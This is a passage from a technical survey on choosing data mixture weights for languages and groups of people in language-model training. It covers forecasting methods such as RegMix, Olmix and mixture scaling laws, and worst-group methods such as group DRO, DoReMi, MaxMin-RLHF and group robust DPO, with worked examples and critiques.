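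Chung and colleagues compared the two rules on 107 language varieties. With a low temperature, loss stayed far higher on Yoruba than on English, and larger models hardly narrowed the gap. With a high temperature, the largest model clearly overfitted the Yoruba text, while the smallest of the three did so only in a longer run. UniMax narrowed the gap without visible overfitting and did better than both temperatures on a question-answering test in nine languages.

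Repeating a small group's data may also harm other groups. Chung and colleagues cite an earlier finding that repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times can do as much damage as halving the model's size. A developer who raises C's weight to help C could therefore cause negative interference for A and B, even if a single pass over C's data would have been harmless.

Both rules take almost no compute, since they require only a count of the data. UniMax uses a different idea of fairness, giving every language an equal share of the training budget until its text runs out, regardless of how many speakers it has.

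### Forecasts from small training runs

Neither rule accounts for how well the resulting model performs, but forecasting methods do. They involve training small models on various mixtures and using the results to predict how untried mixtures will perform. This research mostly concerns "domains", meaning kinds of text such as code or encyclopedia articles.

In *RegMix*, an influential early example of forecasting, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models of about a million parameters, each on a different mixture of 17 domains, and fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss from its mixture. The regression can score a million new mixtures in under ten seconds. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained a larger model on the result. The small runs took about 2% of the compute needed to train one billion-parameter model.

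To test the forecast, they trained 64 models of that larger size on other mixtures. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97, and the model trained on the recommended mixture had the lowest loss. That mixture also matched or beat DoReMi's, using a tenth of the compute. DoReMi is a method that adjusts the mixture weights during a trial run.

The recipe minimised loss on general web pages because that loss tracked benchmark scores well. A developer who applied the same recipe to groups of people would favour whichever groups' text best helps the model predict ordinary web pages.

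Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested the choices involved in such forecasts while developing the Olmo 3 models. The number of trial runs needed grows in proportion to the number of domains, and they recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for m domains, so 24 domains need 75 runs. For each of 52 tests in mathematics, code and common sense, they fitted a curve of the form

predicted loss = c + exp( a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₘhₘ )

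where the h's are the mixture weights and c and the a's are constants. They then looked for the weights with the lowest average predicted loss, with a limit of four passes over any domain's data. Fitting a separate curve for each test led to a better mixture than fitting one curve to the average, which suggests that developers should also fit a separate curve for each group.

The mixture with the best forecast did not give the best larger model. Chen and colleagues got better results by adding a penalty for moving away from the dataset shares, because the forecasts contain errors that an optimiser exploits. The penalty is sensible for the average but awkward for a small group, because it pulls the group's weight back towards its small share of the data. The case for the penalty also gets stronger as the forecasts get less reliable.

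They also found a way to update a mixture when new datasets arrive without repeating the whole search. The developer keeps the old domains' weights in fixed proportion to one another and searches only for the new domains' weights. Over five updates, this achieved 95% of the gain from repeating the whole search, with 74% fewer trial runs. It works best when the old and new data affect different tests. That condition is likely to fail when a developer adds a group whose data interferes with some existing groups more than others, and the method can only shrink the existing groups' shares by the same proportion.

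### A formula for the best mixture

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, included the size of the model and the amount of training in the forecast. Their simpler formula for the loss on some target text is

L = E + 1 / (C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + Cₖhₖ^γₖ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and h₁ to hₖ the mixture weights of the k domains. The other symbols are constants estimated from small runs. A large C₁ means the first domain is useful for the target. Because the weights appear only in the second term, the best mixture is the same at every scale. In a second version of the formula, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best weights can change as the model or the dataset grows.

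To find the best weights, the method starts from any mixture and calculates how much a small increase in each domain's weight would lower the predicted loss. It multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger for domains that would lower the loss more, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. It repeats these steps until the weights settle. If there are several targets, it minimises the sum of their predicted losses, and the developer can make some targets count more.

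For language models, Shukor and colleagues fitted the formula to training runs on seven domains, using models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They then trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each. Two used weights from the formula, one set chosen to minimise the average loss over the seven domains and the other to minimise the loss on OpenHermes, a small dataset of fine-tuning examples. The table shows the weights of three of the domains and the scores on CORE, a collection of tasks, and MMLU, a set of exam questions.

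| Mixture | Common Crawl | C4 | Wikipedia | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset shares | 52.2% | 26.7% | 3.8% | 52 | 25 |
| Equal shares | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 53 | 30 |
| Lowest average loss | 12.1% | 25.1% | 17.0% | 56 | 32 |
| Lowest OpenHermes loss | 36.9% | 27.8% | 1.0% | 58 | 37 |

The formula worked well here, but the weights depend heavily on the target. Wikipedia gets 17% when the target is an average that includes its own loss. For the OpenHermes target, the formula gave Wikipedia no weight, and the researchers raised this to 1% by hand. The formula would also give no weight to a group whose data doesn't help with the chosen target.

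The forecast also took a lot of compute, with the small runs together using about four times as much as one of the 7-billion-parameter runs. Shukor and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20 different mixtures are enough for up to eight domains, far fewer than they used. The extra compute also matters less if the final model trains for much longer. They didn't study fine-tuning, and they assumed that no domain's data runs out.

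### Does the best small mixture stay the best?

Liu and colleagues assumed that mixtures keep the same ranking as models grow. Chen and colleagues tested this by training small and large models on the same mixtures. The rankings from models with 15 million parameters or more were close to those from models with a billion, with correlations of about 0.89 or higher. For models with a million parameters, the correlation was only 0.73. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' success with models of that size, but their published code suggests that those models had closer to 15 million parameters.

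A more serious problem is that datasets can rank differently on small models than on large ones. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 datasets that differed in their mixture of domains, filtering or removal of duplicates. They tuned the large models' training settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would in practice. Small models trained at ordinary learning rates predicted the resulting ranking poorly, with correlations below 0.75. Even a slight change in a small model's learning rate could reverse the order of two datasets.

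Their explanation is that with very small training steps, datasets rank by how well their gradients agree with the test data's gradient, but with larger steps, the curvature of the loss can change the ranking. They therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. With learning rates below 0.0001, the correlations rose above 0.92.

All of these tests used pretraining, and the largest models in Wang, Wu and colleagues' tests had a billion parameters. They also never repeated data, which is a serious gap for small groups. Chung and colleagues found that overfitting to repeated text appeared mainly in larger models, so a trial on a small model could lead a developer to repeat data far too often. A small trial could also make mixing data from many groups look worse than it would be for a larger model, because limited capacity causes more interference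 in small models. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' refusal experiment, English-only data worked better than data in twelve languages for the smaller model, but much worse for the larger one.

Some newer forecasts try to account for how the effect of a mixture changes with the model's size. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) fitted such a formula to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters and checked the recommended mixture on one with 55 billion. Their method halved the compute needed for the search and improved benchmark results by up to 3% compared with earlier methods.

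### Forecasts for fine-tuning

Small substitutes are even less reliable in fine-tuning, because two models that have gone through different pretraining may need different data. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead run their trials on the model they intend to tune, but with little data. They predict the loss on domain i as

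Lᵢ = Cᵢ·(Nᵢ + kᵢ·Mᵢ^αᵢ)^(−βᵢ) + Eᵢ

Nᵢ is the number of training tokens from domain i, and Mᵢ is the number from all other domains. The term kᵢ·Mᵢ^αᵢ converts the other domains' data into an equivalent number of tokens from domain i. If it equals 5,000, the other domains' data has the same effect as 5,000 extra tokens from domain i.

The method first trains a model on equal amounts of data from every domain. It then retrains with one domain at a time changed to a third, half, two times or three times its original amount. This takes 4K + 1 runs for K domains, or 13 for three. Finally, it fits a curve for each domain and finds the weights that minimise the sum of the predicted losses for the full budget.

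The formula requires kᵢ to be positive, so, like Rolf and colleagues' formula, it can represent positive transfer but not negative interference. It also treats the other domains as interchangeable, so it predicts the same loss for a group whether the rest of the data comes from people who agree with that group or from people who want the opposite.

The researchers' method of estimating transfer has a further problem. They fit each domain's curve to the five runs in which only that domain's data changed, so Mᵢ has the same value in all five. Many combinations of kᵢ and αᵢ therefore fit equally well, and the runs provide no evidence of how transfer changes as the other domains grow. The estimated transfer was also tiny. With the values for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 1.32 million tokens of mathematics and code are equivalent to only about 340 tokens of general instructions.

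Li, Liu and Xing also prove a theorem they call "No Domains Left Behind". At the best mixture, the last token added to each domain that gets data lowers the total loss by the same amount. A domain gets no data only if its first token would lower the loss by no more than that amount. The proof assumes that each domain's loss depends almost entirely on its own share of the data and that every extra token helps less than the one before.

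Groups can gain equally from the last token and still end up with unequal results. Suppose another 1,000 examples would lower group A's loss from 2.0 to 1.9 or group B's from 4.0 to 3.95. The method gives them to A, although B's loss is twice as high. A group that learns slowly because its examples are hard or badly labelled can meet the theorem's condition and still do poorly.

The forecasts were accurate in a simple test that mixed instructions, mathematics and code. Across four models and three data budgets, the recommended mixture's perplexity (a measure of loss, where lower is better) was on average 0.66% higher than that of the best of 21 mixtures tried directly.

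The researchers then reweighted Tülu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, across six skills. The table shows each mixture's average perplexity, followed by its average benchmark score.

| Mixture | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.162 / 50.1 | 2.127 / 61.1 | 2.165 / 64.4 |
| Equal tokens per skill | 2.817 / 49.1 | 2.244 / 63.6 | 2.246 / 67.6 |
| Equal examples per skill | 2.773 / 47.7 | 2.212 / 60.2 | 2.244 / 68.5 |
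| Optimised | 2.150 / 50.4 | 2.080 / 63.8 | 2.133 / 68.0 |

The optimised mixture had the lowest perplexity every time and scored higher than the original on the benchmarks. But on the two larger models, giving every skill the same number of tokens worked almost as well and required no trial runs. Perplexity would have been a poor guide to this, since both equal mixtures had higher perplexity than the original.

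The average also hides a large loss in one skill. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the method raised the share of data for following precise instructions from 2% to 16%. The total amount of data stayed the same, so each of these examples appeared about 7.6 times on average. Perplexity on this skill improved, but the score on the matching benchmark fell from 65.3 to 51.2. Li, Liu and Xing suspect overfitting to the repeated examples. In a similar experiment on another dataset, Orca, perplexity did not predict the benchmark results.

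### Newer methods and preference data

Several later methods reduce the computation needed to search for a mixture. *DomainPilot* (Zhang, 2026) first adjusts the mixture using each domain's training loss, then runs controlled trials to measure how the domains affect one another. On a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the new mixture improved scores on four benchmarks by 1.8% to 3.8% with the same amount of data. *FastMix* (2026) alternates between updating the model and using validation loss to update the mixture weights.

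In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use only one short training run per domain. They average the parameters of the resulting models in different proportions, test the merged models, and use the best proportions as mixture weights. Mixture rankings based on the merged models had a correlation above 0.9 with those from full training. They designed the method for a late stage of pretraining, but it could suit a developer with many groups because testing another mixture requires no further training.

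A mixture may also need updating when the data changes. *CausalMix* (2026) chooses a mixture by considering how much the next examples from each domain would add, and notes that the best mixture can depend on the current state of the data. A group that needed a high weight when its examples were few and noisy may need a lower weight after the developer has collected better examples.

Developers still set much of the mixture for preference data by hand. *AutoMixAlign* (2025), which proposes an automatic alternative, describes the standard practice as running DPO on a weighted sum of the datasets' losses and finding good weights through many experiments. *Olmo 3* (2025) followed this approach. It started with a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts, then tested the effect of removing one kind of prompt or filling half the sample with it. It kept the sample size fixed because more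 preference pairs did not always give a better model.

They also found that adding prompts on a subject did not reliably improve results there. The gain depended on the contrast between the two answers in each pair. The same is likely to hold for groups, so extra prompts from Tamil speakers may do little if the two answers don't differ in ways that matter to them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also found that quality can matter more than quantity. It selected pairs from five public datasets to build a DPO mixture that was 30% smaller than one of them, TuluDPO, and gave better results. The best composition depended on the task.

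### From subjects to groups of people

Apart from the work on languages, these methods assign weights to subjects and sources, such as mathematics, code and Wikipedia. Developers can usually collect or generate more mathematics problems and check the answers automatically. Preference judgements from a small religious community are much scarcer, and only its members can say whether an answer suits them.

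A small sample makes every step of a forecast less reliable. If a reward model predicts 70% of a group's choices correctly on a test set of 200, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is as large as many of the gains in this section. An optimiser that compares thousands of mixtures will tend to pick one whose forecast is too good by chance. Rolf and colleagues' recommended shares for book reviews already showed this kind of instability.

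Mistakes in group labels cause a different problem. In one version of mC4, only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi were well-formed Marathi, while 50% were in other languages and 10% were not language at all. If a developer raised the Marathi weight to 15%, only about 6% of the training data would be well-formed Marathi. Chung and colleagues removed documents with uncertain labels, which eliminated 6% of the corpus but more than 80% of the documents labelled as Welsh, Sindhi or Luxembourgish.

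Labels for people may be worse, because a developer who guesses a rater's religion or politics from their country or writing style will get many cases wrong. The same errors will affect the test data, so a mixture chosen from the forecast could serve the mislabelled people well and the real group badly.

Each document in these experiments belongs to one domain, but a person belongs to many groups. Dividing raters by two sexes, five age bands, four regions and six religions produces 240 combinations, so 10,000 preference pairs would provide about 42 per combination. Chen and colleagues' rule would require 723 trial runs, and Li, Liu and Xing's method 961. Setting a weight for each trait separately needs fewer runs, but the weights then affect one another. If most older raters live in rural areas, giving older raters more weight also gives rural raters more weight.

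The results also depend on how the developer divides the data into groups. Suppose they split group A, which has 90% of the data, into two groups of 45%. With τ = 3.3, temperature sampling raises the combined weight of A's examples from 57% to 68% and cuts C's from 15% to 11%, even though the data is the same. Methods that weight every group's loss equally have a similar problem, since splitting a group in two doubles its influence on the total.

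The hardest problem is the lack of an agreed test loss. Shukor and colleagues could choose a target and show that the resulting model scored higher on common benchmarks. But when groups disagree about what a good answer is, the developer must decide how much each group's loss counts before making a forecast.

If the disagreement is complete, as in the 80:20 example, the forecast adds nothing to that decision because it only returns the weights the developer gave to the groups' losses. With a pooled reward model and enough data, the total loss is lowest when each group's share of the judgements equals its weight. A developer who weights the groups equally will therefore get a recommendation of 50% each, and one who weights them 80:20 will get 80% and 20%.

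## Training for the worst-served group

Forecasting methods set the mixture weights before the main training run. A developer can instead adjust the weights during the run, giving a group more weight while the model serves it badly. Most methods that do this use a worst-group objective, which minimises the loss of the currently worst-served group instead of the average loss.

### How the weights follow the losses

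The best-known version is group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted it to large neural networks. The goal is to find the parameters θ that minimise

max( L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₖ(θ) )

An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group had the highest loss at each step, which was sometimes unstable. Sagawa and colleagues change the weights gradually instead. At each step, they multiply a group's weight by

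exp( η · the group's loss )

and then rescale all the weights to add up to 100%. The constant η sets how quickly the weights respond. The model then takes an ordinary training step with the new weights.

Suppose groups A and B start with equal weights, their losses are 0.5 and 1.5, and η is 0.5. The factors are exp(0.25) = 1.284 for A and exp(0.75) = 2.117 for B, so after rescaling A has 37.8% of the weight and B has 62.2%. The next training step then raises A's loss to 0.6 and lowers B's to 1.2. The new factors are exp(0.3) = 1.350 for A and exp(0.6) = 1.822 for B.

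| | A's loss | B's loss | A's new weight | B's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| Step 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 31.0% | 69.0% |

B's weight rises again although its loss has fallen, because the weights depend on all the losses so far. It will keep rising until B's loss is no higher than A's. If the gap stayed at 0.6, another 20 steps would bring B's weight to 99.9%, and the model would be training on almost nothing else. (Real runs use a much smaller η and update the weights from small samples.)

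Group DRO needs only each group's loss, not a separate gradient for each group, so it takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. It can also be seen as a search for good fixed weights, because Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the losses are convex, some set of fixed weights leads to the same model. With neural networks, such weights may not exist, and finding any that do requires solving the worst-group problem first.

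### Small groups and overfitting

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which an unreliable clue usually gives the right answer. For example, most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, so a model can do well on average by using the background. The smallest groups were 56 of 4,795 bird photographs (waterbirds on land), 1,387 of 162,770 celebrity photographs (blond men), and 1,521 of 206,175 sentence pairs (those in which the second sentence contains a word like "never" but still follows from the first).

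With standard settings, group DRO clearly helped only on the bird photographs. On the celebrity photographs, it classified 41.1% of the worst group's new examples correctly, the same as ordinary training. Both models had fitted their training data almost perfectly, so the worst group's high error rate appeared only on new examples. Because every group's training loss was close to zero, group DRO had little basis for giving any group more weight.

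The remedy was to keep the model from fitting the training data perfectly, either by strongly penalizing large parameters or by stopping training early. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% accuracy on the worst group of celebrities, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training. The next table shows the results after tuning each method separately. "Equal sampling" draws the same number of examples from every group.

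| Data | Smallest group's share | Ordinary training, average / worst group | Equal sampling, average / worst group | Group DRO, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1.2% | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Celebrities | 0.9% | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 0.7% | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The average mostly reflects the large groups, so its fall approximates their loss. On the photographs, equal sampling achieved most of group DRO's gain with a much simpler rule. On the sentence pairs, it slightly lowered the worst group's accuracy, which Sagawa and colleagues attribute to overemphasis on the rarest group.

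Models still overfitted small groups more than large ones. In one bird model with a strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new examples than on training examples for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss before comparing the groups, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group with 56 examples and 0.027 to the loss of a group with 5,600. The adjustment raised the worst group's accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. A larger C helped the small groups but hurt the large ones.

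These gains depend on careful tuning, and the bird experiment made tuning unusually easy. Its validation set, the examples used to choose the settings, had as many waterbirds on land as on water. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. A developer with only 56 preference pairs from a group would have to set some aside for validation, leaving even fewer for training.

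### Hard groups and neglected groups

A high loss doesn't always mean that a group needs more weight. Suppose group A's raters choose the same answer 95% of the time and group B's only 60% of the time. Even a model that predicts these rates exactly has a loss of about 0.20 for A and 0.67 for B. Group DRO would keep moving weight to B, although no amount of training could bring its loss below 0.67.

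*DoReMi* (2023), a method for choosing the mixture of text in pretraining, deals with this by comparing each group's loss with a reference model's. It first trains a small reference model on an ordinary mixture. It then trains a second small model with a group DRO update, but replaces each loss with its excess over the reference model's loss, or with zero if it is lower. In the example, if both models have a loss of 0.67 on B, the excess is zero and B gains no weight. The average weights over this run become the mixture for a large model. Weights from small models worked for models 30 times larger and made training on the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, 2.6 times as fast.

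When the groups are people, the choice of reference model largely determines which group counts as neglected. In the 80:20 example, where two hidden groups always want opposite answers, a reference model fitted to the pooled data has a loss of 0.22 for the larger group and 1.61 for the smaller one. A model that treated the groups equally would have a loss of 0.69 for both. Its excess loss over the reference model would be 0.47 for the larger group and negative for the smaller one, so the method would shift weight to the larger group until the trained model matched the pooled one.

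If each group had its own reference model, the reference loss would be near zero for both groups, and the method would favour equal treatment. But a small group may not have enough data to train a good reference model. A poor reference model would have a high loss, which would make the group look hard to learn when it only lacks data.

### Finding the groups and raising the lowest reward

Preference datasets often don't record which group a rater belongs to. MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose alongside their lower bound on a group's loss, first infers the groups from people's choices. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between sorting people into groups and fitting a model to each group:

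1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. For each person, the method multiplies together the probabilities that a reward model gives to the choices the person made. The person joins the group whose model has the highest product.
3. Each reward model trains on the judgements of the people now in its group.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the groups settle.

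Suppose one reward model gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to a person's three choices, and another gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The products are 0.336 and 0.14, so the person is assigned to the first model's group. Assigning people this way requires several judgements from each person and a dataset that records who made them.

The method then trains the language model with reinforcement learning. In each round, it calculates each group's average reward for the model's current answers and updates the model to raise the lowest average, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

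The algorithm's weak point is that it compares the groups' average rewards. Preference comparisons don't determine the overall level of a group's rewards, so a group can have the lowest average simply because its reward model gives low scores to everything. The published algorithm has no step that puts the rewards on a common scale.

In the film-review experiment, with a 20% minority, MaxMin-RLHF satisfied both groups' tastes, so the majority seems to have lost little. The larger experiments used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating three pairs of groups with opposed tastes. After four rounds of sorting, every simulated user was in the right group. Real people are less consistent than simulated ones, and a developer would not know in advance that there were exactly two groups.

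The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Pair | Group | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled reward, equal shares | Pooled reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | First | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Reading level | Second | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second pair | First | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second pair | Second | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
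| Third pair | First | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third pair | Second | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Compared with the 10:1 pooled models, MaxMin-RLHF improved the second group's results by 10 to 15 points. But it appears to have trained on equal numbers of users from both groups, so much of this difference may come from the data. Compared with pooled models trained on equal shares, which is fairer, it improved the second group's results by 2 to 8 points and the first group's by 1 to 2. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points. All six differences are positive, which is mildly encouraging, but the experiment doesn't show that the method helps a group with a small share of the data.

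### Reweighting preference pairs directly

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group objective to DPO, so it doesn't need separate reward models. The method minimises the highest of the groups' DPO losses and updates the group weights exponentially, as in group DRO. It draws examples from the pooled data, where small groups come up less often, so it divides each example's effect by its group's share of the data. An example from a group with a 10% share therefore counts ten times.

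The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to a group's rewards can't make the group look worse off. But the loss is also high for a group whose members choose inconsistently, and the method does not subtract a reference model's loss as DoReMi does.

Group Robust Preference Optimization also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, if the rewards are fixed and the model can give any answer to any prompt, the model that is best on average is also best for the worst-off group. Such a model can give every group its own best answer. The choice of group weights matters because real models learn from limited data and share parameters between groups.

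In simulations with two groups, the method had a lower worst-group loss than DPO. When the groups differed only in size, weighting examples by the inverse of group size did almost as well. When they were equal in size but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weights had no effect, and only the loss-based weights helped.

The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and survey questions answered by people in five countries. The data included 712 questions for Japan, 572 for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India and 309 for China, so China had the smallest share, at 12%. For each question, the preferred answer was the most popular option in that country and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. Ramesh and colleagues used a variant of DPO called IPO, which trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two answers' scores instead of an ever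 larger one.

Compared with ordinary IPO, the method lowered the worst-served country's loss, raised its accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. Ramesh and colleagues chart these results as averages over five runs, but they don't state in their discussion how much accuracy the better-served countries gained or lost.

Two countries received extra weight. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these are Egypt and Japan. The model already did worse on both before preference training. Both had more data than India and China, so a rule based on dataset size would have missed the problem.

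The team's preference pairs treat the more popular option in each country as that country's answer, which limits what the result means for people there. If 55% of Egyptians choose one option and 45% another, the first counts as Egypt's answer. Training then brings the model closer to the Egyptian majority, possibly at the expense of the other 45%.

### Learning common traits

Chakraborty and colleagues' approach requires a good reward model for every group, which is hard to obtain for a group with little data. In SharedRep-RLHF, Mukherjee and colleagues keep the goal of raising the lowest reward but let the reward models share what they learn. They write group u's reward for an answer as

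r = φ · (B·w_u)

φ is a list of features of the prompt and answer, taken from a language model. Each column of the matrix B describes one trait that people may value, such as brevity, and everyone's judgements help to estimate that column. The list w_u contains the group's own weight for each trait. With 1,000 features and two traits, training a separate reward model for the group would mean estimating 1,000 numbers from its judgements alone. With the shared model, the group's judgements are needed only to estimate its two trait weights, which sum to 100%.

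The table below compares the two kinds of reward model on two tasks with simulated preferences. In the first, GPT-2 writes film reviews. The majority wants short reviews, while the minority mostly wants a positive tone but also some brevity. In the second, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solves mathematics problems. Both groups want correct answers, but the majority gives most weight to brevity and the minority to detailed explanations. Each group's score combines automatic measures of the qualities it wants, and higher scores are better.

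| Task | Minority share | Minority, separate models | Minority, shared traits | Majority, separate models | Majority, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Reviews | 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| Reviews | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
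| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |

On the reviews, both groups did better with shared traits at every share. At face value, the majority was the worse-served group under separate models, and it gained more than the minority. (The groups' scores measure different things, so comparing them is only a rough guide.)

The mathematics results are less consistent. Shared traits helped the minority when it supplied 10% of the data or less, but separate models served it better at 15% and 20%. With separate models, the minority's score fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when its share rose from 1% to 5%. Extra data should not lower the score that much, so results probably vary a lot between training runs.

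A third task tested the case where the majority is worse off. Mukherjee and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on dialogues in which the majority cared mostly about harmlessness and the minority only about helpfulness. With a 1% minority, shared traits raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The method therefore hurt the group its objective should have protected. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the majority's win rate against a model trained on the true scores rose from 41% to 43%, but that gain is small compared with the fall in its average score.

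None of these comparisons includes a model trained on a pooled reward, so they don't show what either group gains or loses by switching from ordinary RLHF to a worst-group method.

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a bound on how much data is enough to identify the worst-off group. The bound depends on Δ, the difference between the worst-off group and the next in how varied their ideal answers are. When Δ is large enough, the bound is proportional to 1/Δ⁴, so halving Δ multiplies the bound by 16. The proof assumes that the group with the most varied ideal answers is the worst off. That assumption can't hold for all reward functions, because adding a constant to a group's rewards changes its average reward without changing its ideal answers.

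### Wrong groups and the cost to everyone else

A worst-group objective can protect only the groups that the developer or the sorting algorithm has identified. Sagawa and colleagues tested how much mistakes in the grouping matter by repeating the celebrity experiment without labels for men and women. Instead, they used a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

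This is a good result for imperfect labels, but lipstick is closely related to sex. A label unrelated to the real division would be useless. Suppose a developer divides raters into rural and urban, and 20% of the raters in each group share a view that the rest reject. The two groups then have the same loss, so their weights stay equal however badly the model serves the 20%.

Dividing people more finely creates a different problem, because a small group can score badly by chance. With 240 groups of 42 preference pairs each, a reward model that is right 70% of the time for every group would still appear to be right only about half the time for the lowest-scoring group. A worst-group method would then give extra weight to a group that was no worse served than the others. A slow update helps by averaging out chance variation between training steps, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative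 set of pairs.

The most common objection is that improving results for the worst group makes them worse for everyone else. If one group's loss is stuck at 1.0, the objective has the same value whether another group's loss is 0.2 or 0.9. When hidden groups disagree completely, helping the worst group unavoidably hurts the others. In the 80:20 example, the worst-group solution treats both groups equally, which raises the average loss across the population from 0.50 to 0.69.

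Sagawa and colleagues can reply that the average fell only slightly in their experiments, but those tasks had correct answers on which all the groups agreed. Ramesh and colleagues accept that the objective may be too cautious and propose a compromise:

(1 − χ) · weighted average loss + χ · highest group loss

Setting χ = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting χ = 1 gives the worst-group objective. With five groups, equal weights in the average and χ = 0.5, every group keeps at least 10% of the total weight. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose χ. They say their method has little advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are similarly hard to learn.

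Brodkey and colleagues replace the worst-group objective with a separate guarantee for every group, including overlapping groups. Their method, GLHF, looks for a model for which no single answer or fixed mixture of answers would be much more popular, on average, with any group. They measure the remaining loss as distortion, which is the value a group would get from its best fixed mixture of answers divided by the value it actually gets. The data required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

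In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning from human feedback. Some of this reduction probably comes from tailoring, because GLHF, unlike the Nash method, has access to each user's groups.

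## Giving groups their own parameters or their own answers

A worst-group objective changes how much each group's data counts, but the groups still train the same parameters. They also get the same answers unless the prompt shows who is asking. A developer can reduce this sharing by giving each group some parameters that other groups' data can't change, or by fitting several reward functions instead of one.

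### A module for each language

Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, added a small module for each language to every layer of a network and shared all other parameters across languages. The developer labels each text with its language, so a Hindi sentence passes through the shared layers and only the Hindi modules. The shared part has 270 million parameters and each language adds 7 million, so a model for 60 languages stores about 690 million parameters but uses only about 277 million on any one text.

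They compared the modular model with one in which all the languages shared a module, so that both did the same amount of computation per text. As the number of languages grew from 13 to 75, the shared model got worse, even when each language kept the same number of training examples. The modular model stayed level or improved slightly. With 60 languages, the modular model averaged 62.8 on finding names in text and 73.5% on XNLI, compared with 58.8 and 72.5% for the shared model. On finding names, Swahili rose from 57.2 with the shared model to 73.4 with the modular one, while Tamil fell from 52.5 to 51.1.

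Modules add capacity and also protect some parameters from conflicting updates, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. It does show that it matters when the modules are added. When Pfeiffer and colleagues added similar modules to an ordinary model late in its pretraining, the results stayed close to those of the ordinary model. They conclude that adding modules later can't undo the damage to the shared parameters, although they tried only one way of dividing the training steps. This is a problem for developers who notice interference during alignment, because the pretrained model is usually fixed by then.

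A model that had modules from the start is easy to extend to new languages. The developer freezes the model and trains only a new module and vocabulary for the added language, so the addition can't affect the existing languages. On XNLI, languages added this way did as well as languages present from the start.

But a module needs enough data to train it. The 75-language model was less stable than the smaller ones, probably because the last 15 languages had so little text that training rarely updated their randomly initialized modules.

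### Separate experts

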